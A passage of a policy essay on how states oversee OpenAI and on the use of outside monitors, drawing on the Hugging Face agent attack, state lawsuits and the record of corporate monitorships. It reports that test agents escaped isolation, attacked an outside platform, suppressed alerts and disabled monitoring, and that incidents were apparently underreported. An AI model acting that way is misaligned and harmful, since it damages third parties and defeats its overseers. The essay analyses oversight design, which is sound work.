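OpenAI must give Bonta "timely information about its operations" before the meetings, but the memorandum does not specifically require it to report safety incidents, such as losing control of an agent. Patient Choice's duty to report probable violations is stricter. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to pay for an engineer to examine its testing or to give one access.

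Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no stipulated penalties, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. The memorandum also has no end date, and OpenAI and the state must both agree in writing to terminate it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured nearly the same safety terms from OpenAI as California did. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for the review. Their expertise suited a corporate transaction but would not have been enough to judge a safety program. OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Her published list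 of commitments does not include regular meetings like California's.

Both attorneys general agreed not to object as long as these conditions were met, and they kept the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Their most drastic option would presumably be to try to undo the restructuring. That would disrupt investors and employees who had relied on it for a year or more, so the threat has the same weakness as the threat to exclude a large drug manufacturer from Medicare.

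The agreements show that a state can obtain safety commitments before anything has gone wrong, which a prosecutor cannot do. But the attorneys general had this opportunity only because OpenAI was a nonprofit that wanted to restructure. A developer that had started as an ordinary company would not have needed their consent.

### The first year and the Hugging Face attack

The safety committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, reported his testimony in a September update. The coalition had little reason to look for evidence that the committee worked, so its account is more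 credible on this point than on some others. It is not clear which models the committee delayed or why.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had meant to keep them apart from one another and from the public internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026).

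OpenAI had several chances to stop the test. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, employees noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were communicating. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not have to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the attack followed within days.

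The safety committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the agents' attack, because it happened during testing. The committee's right to approve safety decisions might have covered the tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

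Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. The memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if they disagree. The committee could therefore probably get its own engineers, but only if the nonprofit asks for them. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, overstates this by saying that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly.

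Whether the nonprofit would ask depends on its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have one director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI did so about six weeks early, in September 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum but not the intent, which seems fair, although Bonta had accepted that minimum.

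Another advocacy coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, had already asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta has since sued OpenAI, but apparently not for breaking the memorandum.

### What California has asked for

The first demands after the attack came in an August 2026 letter to OpenAI from a coalition of attorneys general, and they had no legal force. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the coalition complained that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely.

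Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued on November 16. IBTimes UK describes two claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community, because the potential damage outweighs the tests' social value. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

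The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. YAC News reports a further allegation that OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public heard about roughly a third of the cases.

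They may not cover the same kind of event. An agent that briefly exceeds its instructions inside a test might belong in a confidential list for the state but not in a public report about attacks on other organizations. The gap would be more damaging if the unpublished cases included serious break-ins. Somebody would have to read the underlying records to find out, and the two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has provided. In its complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state describes OpenAI's answers as mostly "publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts", along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

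OpenAI replies that it has been transparent. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He also complained that the suit singles out OpenAI. That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

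The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the nonprofit and the company. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 11 minutes. As with FTC penalties, the total could be far higher if the judge counted violations differently. The orders to change OpenAI's practices could still matter more for safety than the penalties.

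Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These monitoring systems would be software or staff that watch OpenAI's agents, rather than an outside monitor overseeing the company. IBTimes UK's account of the state's demands does not mention an outside monitor. Bonta could still ask for one in a court order or settlement. He would have good reason to, because otherwise the state would have to rely on OpenAI to confirm that its new environments were secure, and OpenAI had mistakenly believed that its old one was secure.

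### Florida's request for an approver

Florida wants an outside overseer with much more power. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had put speed and profit ahead of users' safety. In late September, he filed a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. The motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI models "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or misrepresenting its safety.

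Uthmeier's most unusual argument is that OpenAI has already endorsed the idea. Altman had called for AI companies to slow down, and Uthmeier claims in the motion that OpenAI has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes a video in which Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said. But a company can want a slowdown that includes its competitors and still not want one that applies only to itself. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the entire industry.

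The request is also very broad, because a ban on developing "any" model without approval would cover a small program that OpenAI built to detect dangerous requests as well as its next flagship. Much of the original lawsuit concerns what ChatGPT tells its users, including the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI could argue that a ban on unapproved development, most of which happens outside Florida, goes much further than is needed to address those harms. The motion also cites the Hugging Face attack, which gives Florida a better reason to ask for control over development, but a judge would have to accept that reason before it was tested at trial.

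The Associated Press reported that at least eight other states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its case. If several of these states obtained their own outside reviewers, OpenAI might have to satisfy reviewers who disagreed. Such disagreement would be a nuisance if the reviewers only wrote reports, but if each could block a model, the strictest would in effect decide for the whole country.

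### Auditors and approvers

An auditor examines what a company does and reports on it, while an approver has to agree before the company can go ahead. Facebook's privacy assessor is an auditor, although the FTC's 2023 proposal would have made it partly an approver. OpenAI's safety committee is an approver inside the organization, and Florida wants an approver outside it.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and the Friday before, an outside reviewer discovers that staff skipped a required hacking test. If the reviewer is an auditor, they warn the attorney general, but the developer can still release the model. The state then has to decide whether to go to court, perhaps after millions of people have started using the model. If the reviewer is an approver, the developer has to run the test or persuade a judge to overrule the reviewer before releasing the model. An approver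 can prevent harm that an auditor could only report, but can also delay a safe model by being slow or mistaken.

Waiting for approval could slow releases considerably. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days and each approval adds 30 days at the end, the wait takes up more than a quarter of the time between releases. The approver could shorten it by working alongside the developer's own testers, but would need skilled staff and continuous access. A court order would also need to set a deadline for each decision and specify what happens if the approver misses it.

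An approver would also need a standard for deciding whether test results are good enough, and there is no accepted standard for how safe a frontier model must be. An auditor can do useful work without one, such as reporting that a developer ran nine of its ten required tests. An approver who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delay will tend to refuse or ask for more tests. If an approved model caused harm, the developer would also cite the approval in its defense, whereas an auditor's report leaves the company responsible for the decision.

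The timing of the approval matters just as much. An approver who looked only at finished models would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Approving "development" as a whole might not have worked either, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The decision to resume the hacking tests on July 7 most needed a second opinion. An order could require approval for specific steps, such as restarting a test after agents have broken its rules, without requiring it for ordinary research.

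An auditor could also have helped, but only by checking often. A yearly review would probably have missed the whole episode, while a weekly review of incident records could have found the June 27 warning before the tests resumed. The auditor would need more than the company's automatic alerts. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI discovered that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress such alerts and disable monitoring.

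California might get much of the benefit of an outside approver by adding an auditor to its existing arrangement. The safety committee would keep the power to stop a model, and the auditor would report serious warnings to both the committee and the attorney general. The directors could still let a test continue, but they could not later claim they hadn't been warned of the danger.

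## Who chooses, pays and hears from the monitor

An outside auditor at OpenAI would help California only if the state could trust the auditor's reports. That depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who receives the reports, and how much of them the public can read. These questions apply to any monitor, and a monitor may be independent in some respects but not others.

| Part of independence | Usual rule in a federal criminal settlement | Risk | Alternatives |
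|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company proposes candidates and prosecutors choose one | The company leaves out anyone likely to be tough | The government nominates, a judge appoints, or an official picks at random from a qualified list |
| Payment | The company pays, often by the hour | The monitor goes easy to win future work, or does unnecessary work to raise the bill | A fixed fee, or payment from an account the company doesn't control |
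| Reporting line | The monitor reports to both the company and prosecutors | The monitor becomes too close to one of them | Reports to a judge or regulator |
| Publication | The reports stay confidential | Outsiders cannot tell whether the company reformed | A public summary, with sensitive details in a sealed annex |

### Selection and payment

Prosecutors normally have to choose the monitor from a list drawn up by the company. Candidates know that another company will draw up the next list, and that a reputation for harshness won't help them get on it. Prosecutors also have their own biases. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke, writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that most monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even where the company's failure was in engineering.

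A judge can sometimes choose a better monitor than the government and the company would. In 2016, a federal court in New York rejected all three candidates they had proposed in one case and appointed its own monitor. The court considered two of the three underqualified, and one was a full-time law student, according to LexBlog.

The best evidence on what happens when a company hires its own reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who takes pollution readings three times a year and reports them to the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a license, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the license for false reports. But plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were probably inventing the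 readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

- **Selection:** They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Other plants paid about 24,000 on average.
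- **Backchecks:** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- **Accuracy bonus:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues note in a research summary that auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of plants exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent did. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from better people taking the job.

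Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

These results transfer only partly to corporate monitors. A company under a DPA can't dismiss its monitor over a bad report, so the monitor has less reason to lie than an auditor in Gujarat did. Nobody can remeasure a company's culture the way an engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take a comparable reading. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They couldn't tell how much each of the four changes had contributed, although they expected the changes to work best together. Backchecks alone, for example, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

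Still, the experiment gives reason not to rely on licenses and rotation, since Gujarat already had both. Backchecks would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. If a monitor reported that an AI developer's test environments were secure, a second team could retest a random sample without telling the monitor which ones.

### Apple and the monitor it did not want

A monitor the company didn't choose can cause the opposite problem. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices, and ordered it to accept a monitor. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated the monitor, Michael Bromwich, and had the power to approve his fees.

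Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 percent administrative fee, according to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015). He also wanted to charge $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer, because he was not an antitrust expert. He billed $138,432 in his first two weeks.

The order required Bromwich to assess Apple's antitrust policies and training as they stood 90 days after his appointment, but he asked to interview directors within six days. When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the board, urging them to deal with him directly. All his previous assignments had come from settlements, and he seems to have expected the same cooperation from Apple, which was appealing the judgment against it. In his first report, which Justia's *Unites States of America v. Apple, Inc.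 et al* reproduces, Bromwich complained that Apple's court filings had mischaracterized his attempts to obtain basic information.

Apple asked the judge to remove its monitor in January 2014, after the plaintiffs had filed a declaration from him supporting their side. The judge refused, and the appeals court upheld that decision in May 2015, partly because any replacement would also need to be paid. But it criticized letting Apple's opponents set the fee of a monitor they had nominated, calling the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances".

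An earlier panel of the same court had narrowed Bromwich's job. He could assess Apple's compliance program and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether employees were obeying antitrust law. He could request only the documents and interviews he needed for that assessment. A similar limit at an AI developer would let a monitor review the rules for testing agents, but not check whether researchers followed them.

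Judge Jesse Furman wrote separately that Apple shared the blame. The order let Apple take objections to the plaintiffs within ten days and then to the judge. Apple mostly ignored this process and complained about the hourly rate only after nearly two months. The two sides then went to mediation and apparently agreed on $1,000 an hour. A court could probably avoid much of this trouble by approving a budget before the monitor starts and making someone other than the plaintiffs responsible for it.

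### Adviser or government agent

Under Morford's principles, a monitor is not an agent of the company or the government. Root Martinez, then publishing as Veronica Root, thought this misdescribed the job. *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship* (Root, 2014) argued that companies see the monitor as the government's agent, although the monitor also serves the company much as a legal counselor would. The monitor works out what went wrong, why, and how the company could prevent a repeat.

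That work requires employees to be candid. An engineer who ignored an alert may explain why to an adviser, but is more likely to call a lawyer if the answer will go directly to a prosecutor. Root proposed a law to protect communications among the monitor, the company and the government, so that everyone would know in advance what would stay confidential. She acknowledged that such a law might lead a monitor to shield the company's misconduct, and that a closer relationship between the two might let the company capture the monitor.

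The proposal would make more sense for advice than for evidence of danger. The Stericycle agreement already separated the two, sending ordinary recommendations to the company and suspected misconduct to prosecutors first. An AI company's monitor could discuss the design of a new test privately with the company's engineers, but would have to tell the government immediately if an agent escaped from that test.

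### The HSBC report

Keeping reports from the public is harder to justify when the monitored company later causes a disaster. A lawyer named Cole spent the four years before the 2008 financial crash filing reports on the insurer AIG, which paid his firm about $20 million, according to the Daily Journal. AIG then needed a $182.5 billion bailout. Congress demanded the reports, which a court had barred the parties from making public. Publishing them might not have prevented the collapse, but it would have let others judge whether he was examining the right things.

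In 2012, the British bank HSBC agreed to pay over $1.9 billion and accept a monitor for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement over lax controls on money laundering. The law professor Garrett (2016) saw cause for real concern about the bank as the monitor's reports came in. A member of the public asked for access, and the trial judge ordered the release of a report with some passages blacked out. He reasoned that he was supervising the agreement and would need the report to resolve the case, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Denies Public Access to Monitors Reports on Separation of Powers*. HSBC and the government appealed.

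In July 2017, the appeals court unanimously reversed the order, as described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds That US Deferred Prosecution Agreements Are Not Subject* (2017). The public has a right to see "judicial documents", meaning those that help a judge do the court's work. Because a judge has so little to do under a DPA, the court concluded in *United States v. HSBC* (vLex) that the report was "not now relevant" to that work. It might become relevant if prosecutors accused a company of breach and a judge had to rule on the matter, but the public would then be learning about the problem very late.

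The ruling follows the same reasoning as the Fokker decision a year earlier. Courts will therefore seldom help outsiders obtain a DPA monitor's report unless the parties have agreed to publish it.

### The case for a short public report

To get around the problem, Root Martinez proposed in an interview, Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), that every monitor write a short, separate report for the public when the monitorship ends. It would explain what the monitor and the company did and whether the reforms worked. The monitor would sign it and attest that it was true, and both the company and the government agency would publish it online.

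She doesn't want to publish the reports that monitors already write. They can be long and technical, and monitors who feared publication might switch to oral briefings, since no law requires written reports. Her proposal is therefore compatible with her earlier case for confidentiality, because employees could still speak privately to the monitor while the public learned the result.

Defenders of secrecy argue that employees may stop trusting a monitor if they know its report will become public. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets and giving plaintiffs evidence for lawsuits. Some argue that the public doesn't need the reports because the government reads them on its behalf, but this is the weakest argument, since the public also needs to know whether the government acted on what it read. The concern about employees' trust is more serious, but a short report that doesn't identify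 them should largely address it. Volkswagen's settlement over diesel emissions required it to publish its monitor's reports, so publication is at least feasible.

A single report at the end of a three-year monitorship would come too late for AI, because the developer might have released nine or ten more major models by then. Short public reports every six months would be more useful, although the monitor would have to leave more out of them.

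### Independence in a small field

An AI developer's monitor would need people who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for the companies that build them. Monitors are usually barred from having ties to the company, and the Department of Justice's 2023 policy for consumer protection cases also bars ties to its employees, officers and directors. Read literally, the policy could exclude anyone with a former colleague at the developer.

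Financial ties create further conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organizations that could come to depend on one developer's contracts. Their staff may also hold shares that they received in an earlier job and can't yet sell. Shares in a competitor would be a conflict too, because their owner could profit if the monitor delayed the developer's next model.

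Developers have influence even over assessors who take no money from them, because a research group that needs early access to new models has a reason not to offend the companies that grant it. METR has analyzed incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. That experience would be valuable in a monitor, but as a company's monitor METR might have to review events it had already examined for that company and admit to anything it had missed.

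*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and that people moving in either direction between developers and auditors observe cooling-off periods. Several of its authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they know these conflicts firsthand but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

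Cooling-off rules would leave a monitor's engineers with outdated knowledge in such a fast-moving field. At the current pace of releases, an engineer who had been away for two years would have missed six or seven major models. It would be more practical to exclude recent employees of the monitored developer but accept people from elsewhere who disclosed their ties and sold any shares in AI companies. A ban on joining the developer afterwards would do less damage to the team's knowledge, although good engineers might refuse the job unless the pay made up for it. A court could also forbid the developer to retaliate against an assessor by cutting off their normal model access.

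Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay assessors, much as the central pool did in Gujarat. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would suit routine assessments, but it would be a strange way to pay for a monitor imposed over one company's violation, because competitors would share the cost. That company could instead deposit the monitor's approved budget with the court, which would pay the invoices. The fund could still give courts more people to choose from by supporting assessors who don't depend on any single developer.

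Publication carries a particular risk in AI because a report that describes a security weakness could help someone exploit it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Apple's monitor similarly filed a 144-page "non-confidential version" with the court (Bromwich, 2015, *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*).

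Suppose a monitor finds that three of a developer's eight test environments are not properly isolated. The public summary could state that number and the repair deadline, while a sealed annex explained the weaknesses. If even the number would encourage attacks, the monitor could withhold it until the repairs were finished. The developer should be able to correct errors and argue for secrecy, but a judge or agency should decide what goes into the annex. Otherwise, embarrassing findings would tend to be sealed along with dangerous ones.

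The parties would need to settle these rules when they create the monitorship, since the HSBC decision leaves little chance of making the reports public later under a DPA. California may be in a better position than federal prosecutors. If it won a court order against OpenAI that included a monitor reporting to the judge, the judge would need the reports to enforce the order.

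## What monitors cost and whether they work

Most monitors' reports stay confidential, so outsiders need other evidence to judge whether monitors justify their fees. Company accounts and official reviews provide some evidence, and studies of police departments provide more because researchers can count the people who die in encounters with officers.

### What companies pay

In November 2009, GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified about a survey of 13 companies that had hired monitors under DPAs or NPAs. Their monitors cost between $8,000 and $2.1 million a month. Eight companies gave total costs, which ranged from $200,000 to $38.7 million. The median was about $4.8 million, but the most expensive monitorship cost more than the other seven combined. Famous bills like Zimmer's are therefore a poor guide to the usual cost.

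Seven of the companies disclosed the hourly rates of their monitors' teams. Each team's top rate was between $290 and $895, less than the $1,265 that Apple's monitor proposed four years later.

Nine of the 13 companies thought the total cost was reasonable for the work, and three did not. Many complaints were about how much the monitors did. One company said that 20 to 30 lawyers billed it every day, and that the monitor's team attended a community service organization's meeting although the case concerned securities fraud. That monitor declined to speak to GAO, so we have only the company's account. A small company said its monitor failed to submit the required reports for two years and then charged unexpectedly high fees to catch up.

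The companies had little leverage over their monitors. None of the 26 agreements GAO reviewed on this point let the company end the monitorship. One company complained to the U.S. attorney about its monitor's proposed fees before signing the contract. The U.S. attorney told it to settle the fees with the monitor quickly, and the company signed despite its objections because it did not want to start on bad terms. Galeotti's fee caps should help with such disputes.

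The survey doesn't name the companies, so readers can't compare the fees with the companies' fines or revenue. The accounts of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, allow that comparison. In 2012, MoneyGram admitted aiding wire fraud and failing to maintain an effective program against money laundering. It forfeited $100 million and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Moneygram International Inc. Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Wire Fraud Violations*. In November 2018, it agreed to forfeit another $125 million and extend the agreement by 30 months. MoneyGram (2020) reported its direct monitor costs separately from the cost of its own compliance improvements.

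| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct monitor costs | $11.3 million | $13.9 million |
| MoneyGram's own compliance enhancement program | $12.9 million | $8.9 million |
| Revenue | $1,447.6 million | $1,285.1 million |
| Monitor costs as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Monitor costs as a share of the $125 million forfeited | 9% | 11% |

Over the two years, MoneyGram spent slightly more on the monitor than on the program the monitor was reviewing, though the program's cost presumably excludes ordinary compliance staff. The monitor's costs were one percent of revenue, but in 2019 they equaled more than a quarter of MoneyGram's operating income, and the company lost $60.3 million that year.

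Danforth Newcomb, who monitored the manufacturer York International in a foreign bribery case, told Corporate Crime Reporter that fees are only a small part of the cost, since a company may have to make expensive changes to satisfy a monitor. But not all of those changes should be counted as a cost of having a monitor. A company that broke the law probably needed better controls anyway, and a settlement can require them without a monitor, as Boeing's 2025 agreement did.

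### What the Justice Department measured

GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), published a month after the testimony, identified 152 DPAs and NPAs signed between 1993 and September 2009. Prosecutors required a monitor in 48 of them, just under a third. Monitors seem to have become less common after Morford's March 2008 memo, since only six of the next 35 agreements required one.

The Department's records were incomplete. It did not track all its agreements centrally until 2009. GAO asked for the 129 reports that monitors should have submitted under 24 of the agreements, and the Department could produce only 117. Monitors may never have submitted some of the missing reports. The Department had misplaced others or had no record of them because they were given orally.

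The Department also had no measure of whether the agreements reformed companies. It reported that 92 percent of its criminal cases ended favorably, but that figure covered every kind of crime and did not measure how companies behaved afterwards. Officials, monitors and companies suggested two measures to GAO.

One measure was whether the company committed another crime, but the Department would have to decide what counts as a repeat offense. It is unclear, for example, whether a company that settles over illegal commodities trading and later pays a bribe has reoffended, or whether one employee's crime should count against a company of 100,000 people. Officials added that the Department had neither the resources nor the mission to watch companies after their agreements ended.

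The other measure was whether the company met the terms of its agreement. Most of the companies and monitors who discussed this measure liked it, and the Department could calculate it easily. GAO knew of one company that prosecutors had charged for violating its DPA and two whose agreements they had extended. A senior Department lawyer took the rarity of such cases as a sign that the agreements worked. But prosecutors decide whether a company has breached its agreement, and they have good reasons not to find a breach. Some of the 152 agreements were also still running.

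Whether MoneyGram's monitorship succeeded depends on the measure. The 2018 amendment to its agreement, which the Department of Justice published, refers to weaknesses in MoneyGram's system for stopping fraudulent transfers and to its failure to disclose them adequately to the government. The company had to keep its monitor for the extra term. Jaeger's *Monitor certifies MoneyGram's AML program after lengthy DPA* reports that the monitor eventually approved the company's program against money laundering, and that MoneyGram announced eight years after signing that it had met its obligations. The case was a success if we count completed agreements, but it looks much less like one if we count what went wrong along the way, including the fraud whose victims were supposed to receive the second $125 million. Neither measure shows whether there would have been more fraud without a monitor.

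Companies often start reforming before they sign an agreement, partly because prosecutors consider such reforms when deciding how to treat them. GAO also recognized that this makes it hard to credit the agreement with the results. The Department accepted GAO's recommendation to develop performance measures. Good measures matter even more under Galeotti's cost-benefit test, because prosecutors can only guess at what a monitor adds without evidence comparing settlements with and without monitors.

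### Fifteen nursing home companies

*Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examines what happened after 15 companies received monitors' advice. The companies operated 1,104 homes in total, and their agreements began between June 2000 and December 2005. Each company paid for a quality monitor that the inspector general had selected.

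The inspector general's staff read all 168 reports the monitors had submitted by the end of 2006 and picked out 611 recommendations, suggestions and concerns. They could follow up 485 of these in later reports, and the companies had acted on 75 percent of those. For another 18 percent, later reports did not mention the problem, which the monitors took to mean the company had dealt with it. The monitors had to repeat the remaining 6 percent.

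Three companies resisted at first. The owners of one home tried to replace their monitor, another company refused to pay, and a third took ten months to sign the monitor's contract. The inspector general rejected the first company's request and used monetary penalties to make the other two comply. According to the monitors, all three eventually cooperated.

Head offices therefore mostly did what the monitors asked. It is less clear how much changed in the homes. Federal rules require every home to have a quality committee that meets at least quarterly, so the inspector general asked a sample of 407 homes for the committee's minutes and received some from 350. The table shows estimates for the four largest chains.

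| Share of homes whose minutes showed | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C | Chain D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting in every required quarter | 46% | 60% | 68% | 90% |
| Consistent follow-up on action plans | 10% | 9% | 34% | 55% |
| Consistent analysis of root causes | 2% | 0% | 9% | 35% |

A busy nursing director may fix a problem without writing it down, so bad minutes do not prove that care was bad. But some local managers clearly ignored head office. One administrator kept the new procedure manuals in her car because she thought nothing needed to change, and the company replaced her.

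The study did not establish whether residents received better care. The inspector general had planned to use state inspections and indicators such as falls, but dropped the plan because the industry had no agreed standard for an acceptable level. That decision seems too cautious, because staff could have compared the change in falls at the monitored homes with the change at similar homes without a monitor, without deciding how many falls were acceptable.

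Representatives of all 15 companies named at least one benefit of their agreements, and four companies directly credited the agreements with better care. Several companies were still under agreements with the agency asking the questions, which is a reason to treat their answers with caution. Some companies also complained that the money they spent on monitors could have paid for more staff or better buildings.

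Outsiders have trouble checking afterward what happened under these agreements. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients' interests, could not find out whether the owners of a healthcare facility had complied with a 2006 integrity agreement or what the original case was about. The inspector general's website no longer included the agreement.

### Police departments under court monitors

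Studies of police departments come closer to measuring what a monitor adds. The Justice Department can investigate a local department for a pattern of misconduct, usually after a notorious use of force. It can then negotiate a consent decree, a binding reform agreement that a federal judge oversees. Judges often but not always appoint a monitoring team, so researchers can compare decrees with and without one.

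Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, used data from 2000 to 2016 on more than 900 police departments, 36 of which had had some kind of federal intervention. Her figures on deaths came from Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from public records, news reports and volunteers' contributions. Goh says official sources almost certainly miss about half of these deaths.

| Federal action | Change in deaths |
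|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter recommending reforms, with no legal force | 85% more |

A 29 percent reduction would mean about seven deaths a year in a department that would otherwise have had ten. If monitors caused the difference, the decrees would not have saved lives without them.

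There are two reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The 36 departments were divided among different kinds of intervention, so each estimate relies on a small number of them and could easily have missed a real reduction under unmonitored decrees. Judges also didn't assign monitors at random, and may have appointed them in cities with more money or more ambitious decrees.

Investigations were associated with nearly as large a reduction as monitored decrees, so some of the improvement may have come from federal attention, or from departments returning to normal after the unusually bad period that prompted the investigation.

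The strangest result is that deaths rose by 85 percent in departments that received letters. Goh suggests that these departments saw the letters as a minor penalty and carried on as before, which would explain why deaths did not fall, but not why they rose. These departments were probably different in some other way, and if so, departments with monitors may have been different too.

Other assessments of police monitors differ. Chicago's police department came under a monitored decree in 2019. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, finds no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department. It also reports some evidence that the process leading up to the decree made crime worse. But the report covers only one city, where reforms were unfinished, and these decrees can take a long time. The one in Los Angeles took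 12 years. The policing scholar Walker is more favorable, writing that the federal program created "a web of accountability" that no earlier police reform effort had matched. The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, because a system can hold officers accountable without reducing deaths.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing how often companies with and without monitors break the law again can hide even a large benefit from monitoring, because prosecutors try to impose monitors on the companies most likely to reoffend.

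Suppose prosecutors settle with 100 high-risk companies and 100 low-risk ones. Without monitors, 40 percent of the high-risk companies and 10 percent of the low-risk companies would commit another crime within five years. A monitor halves both rates. Prosecutors assign monitors to 80 of the high-risk companies and 20 of the low-risk ones.

| Companies that reoffend | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
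|---|---|---|
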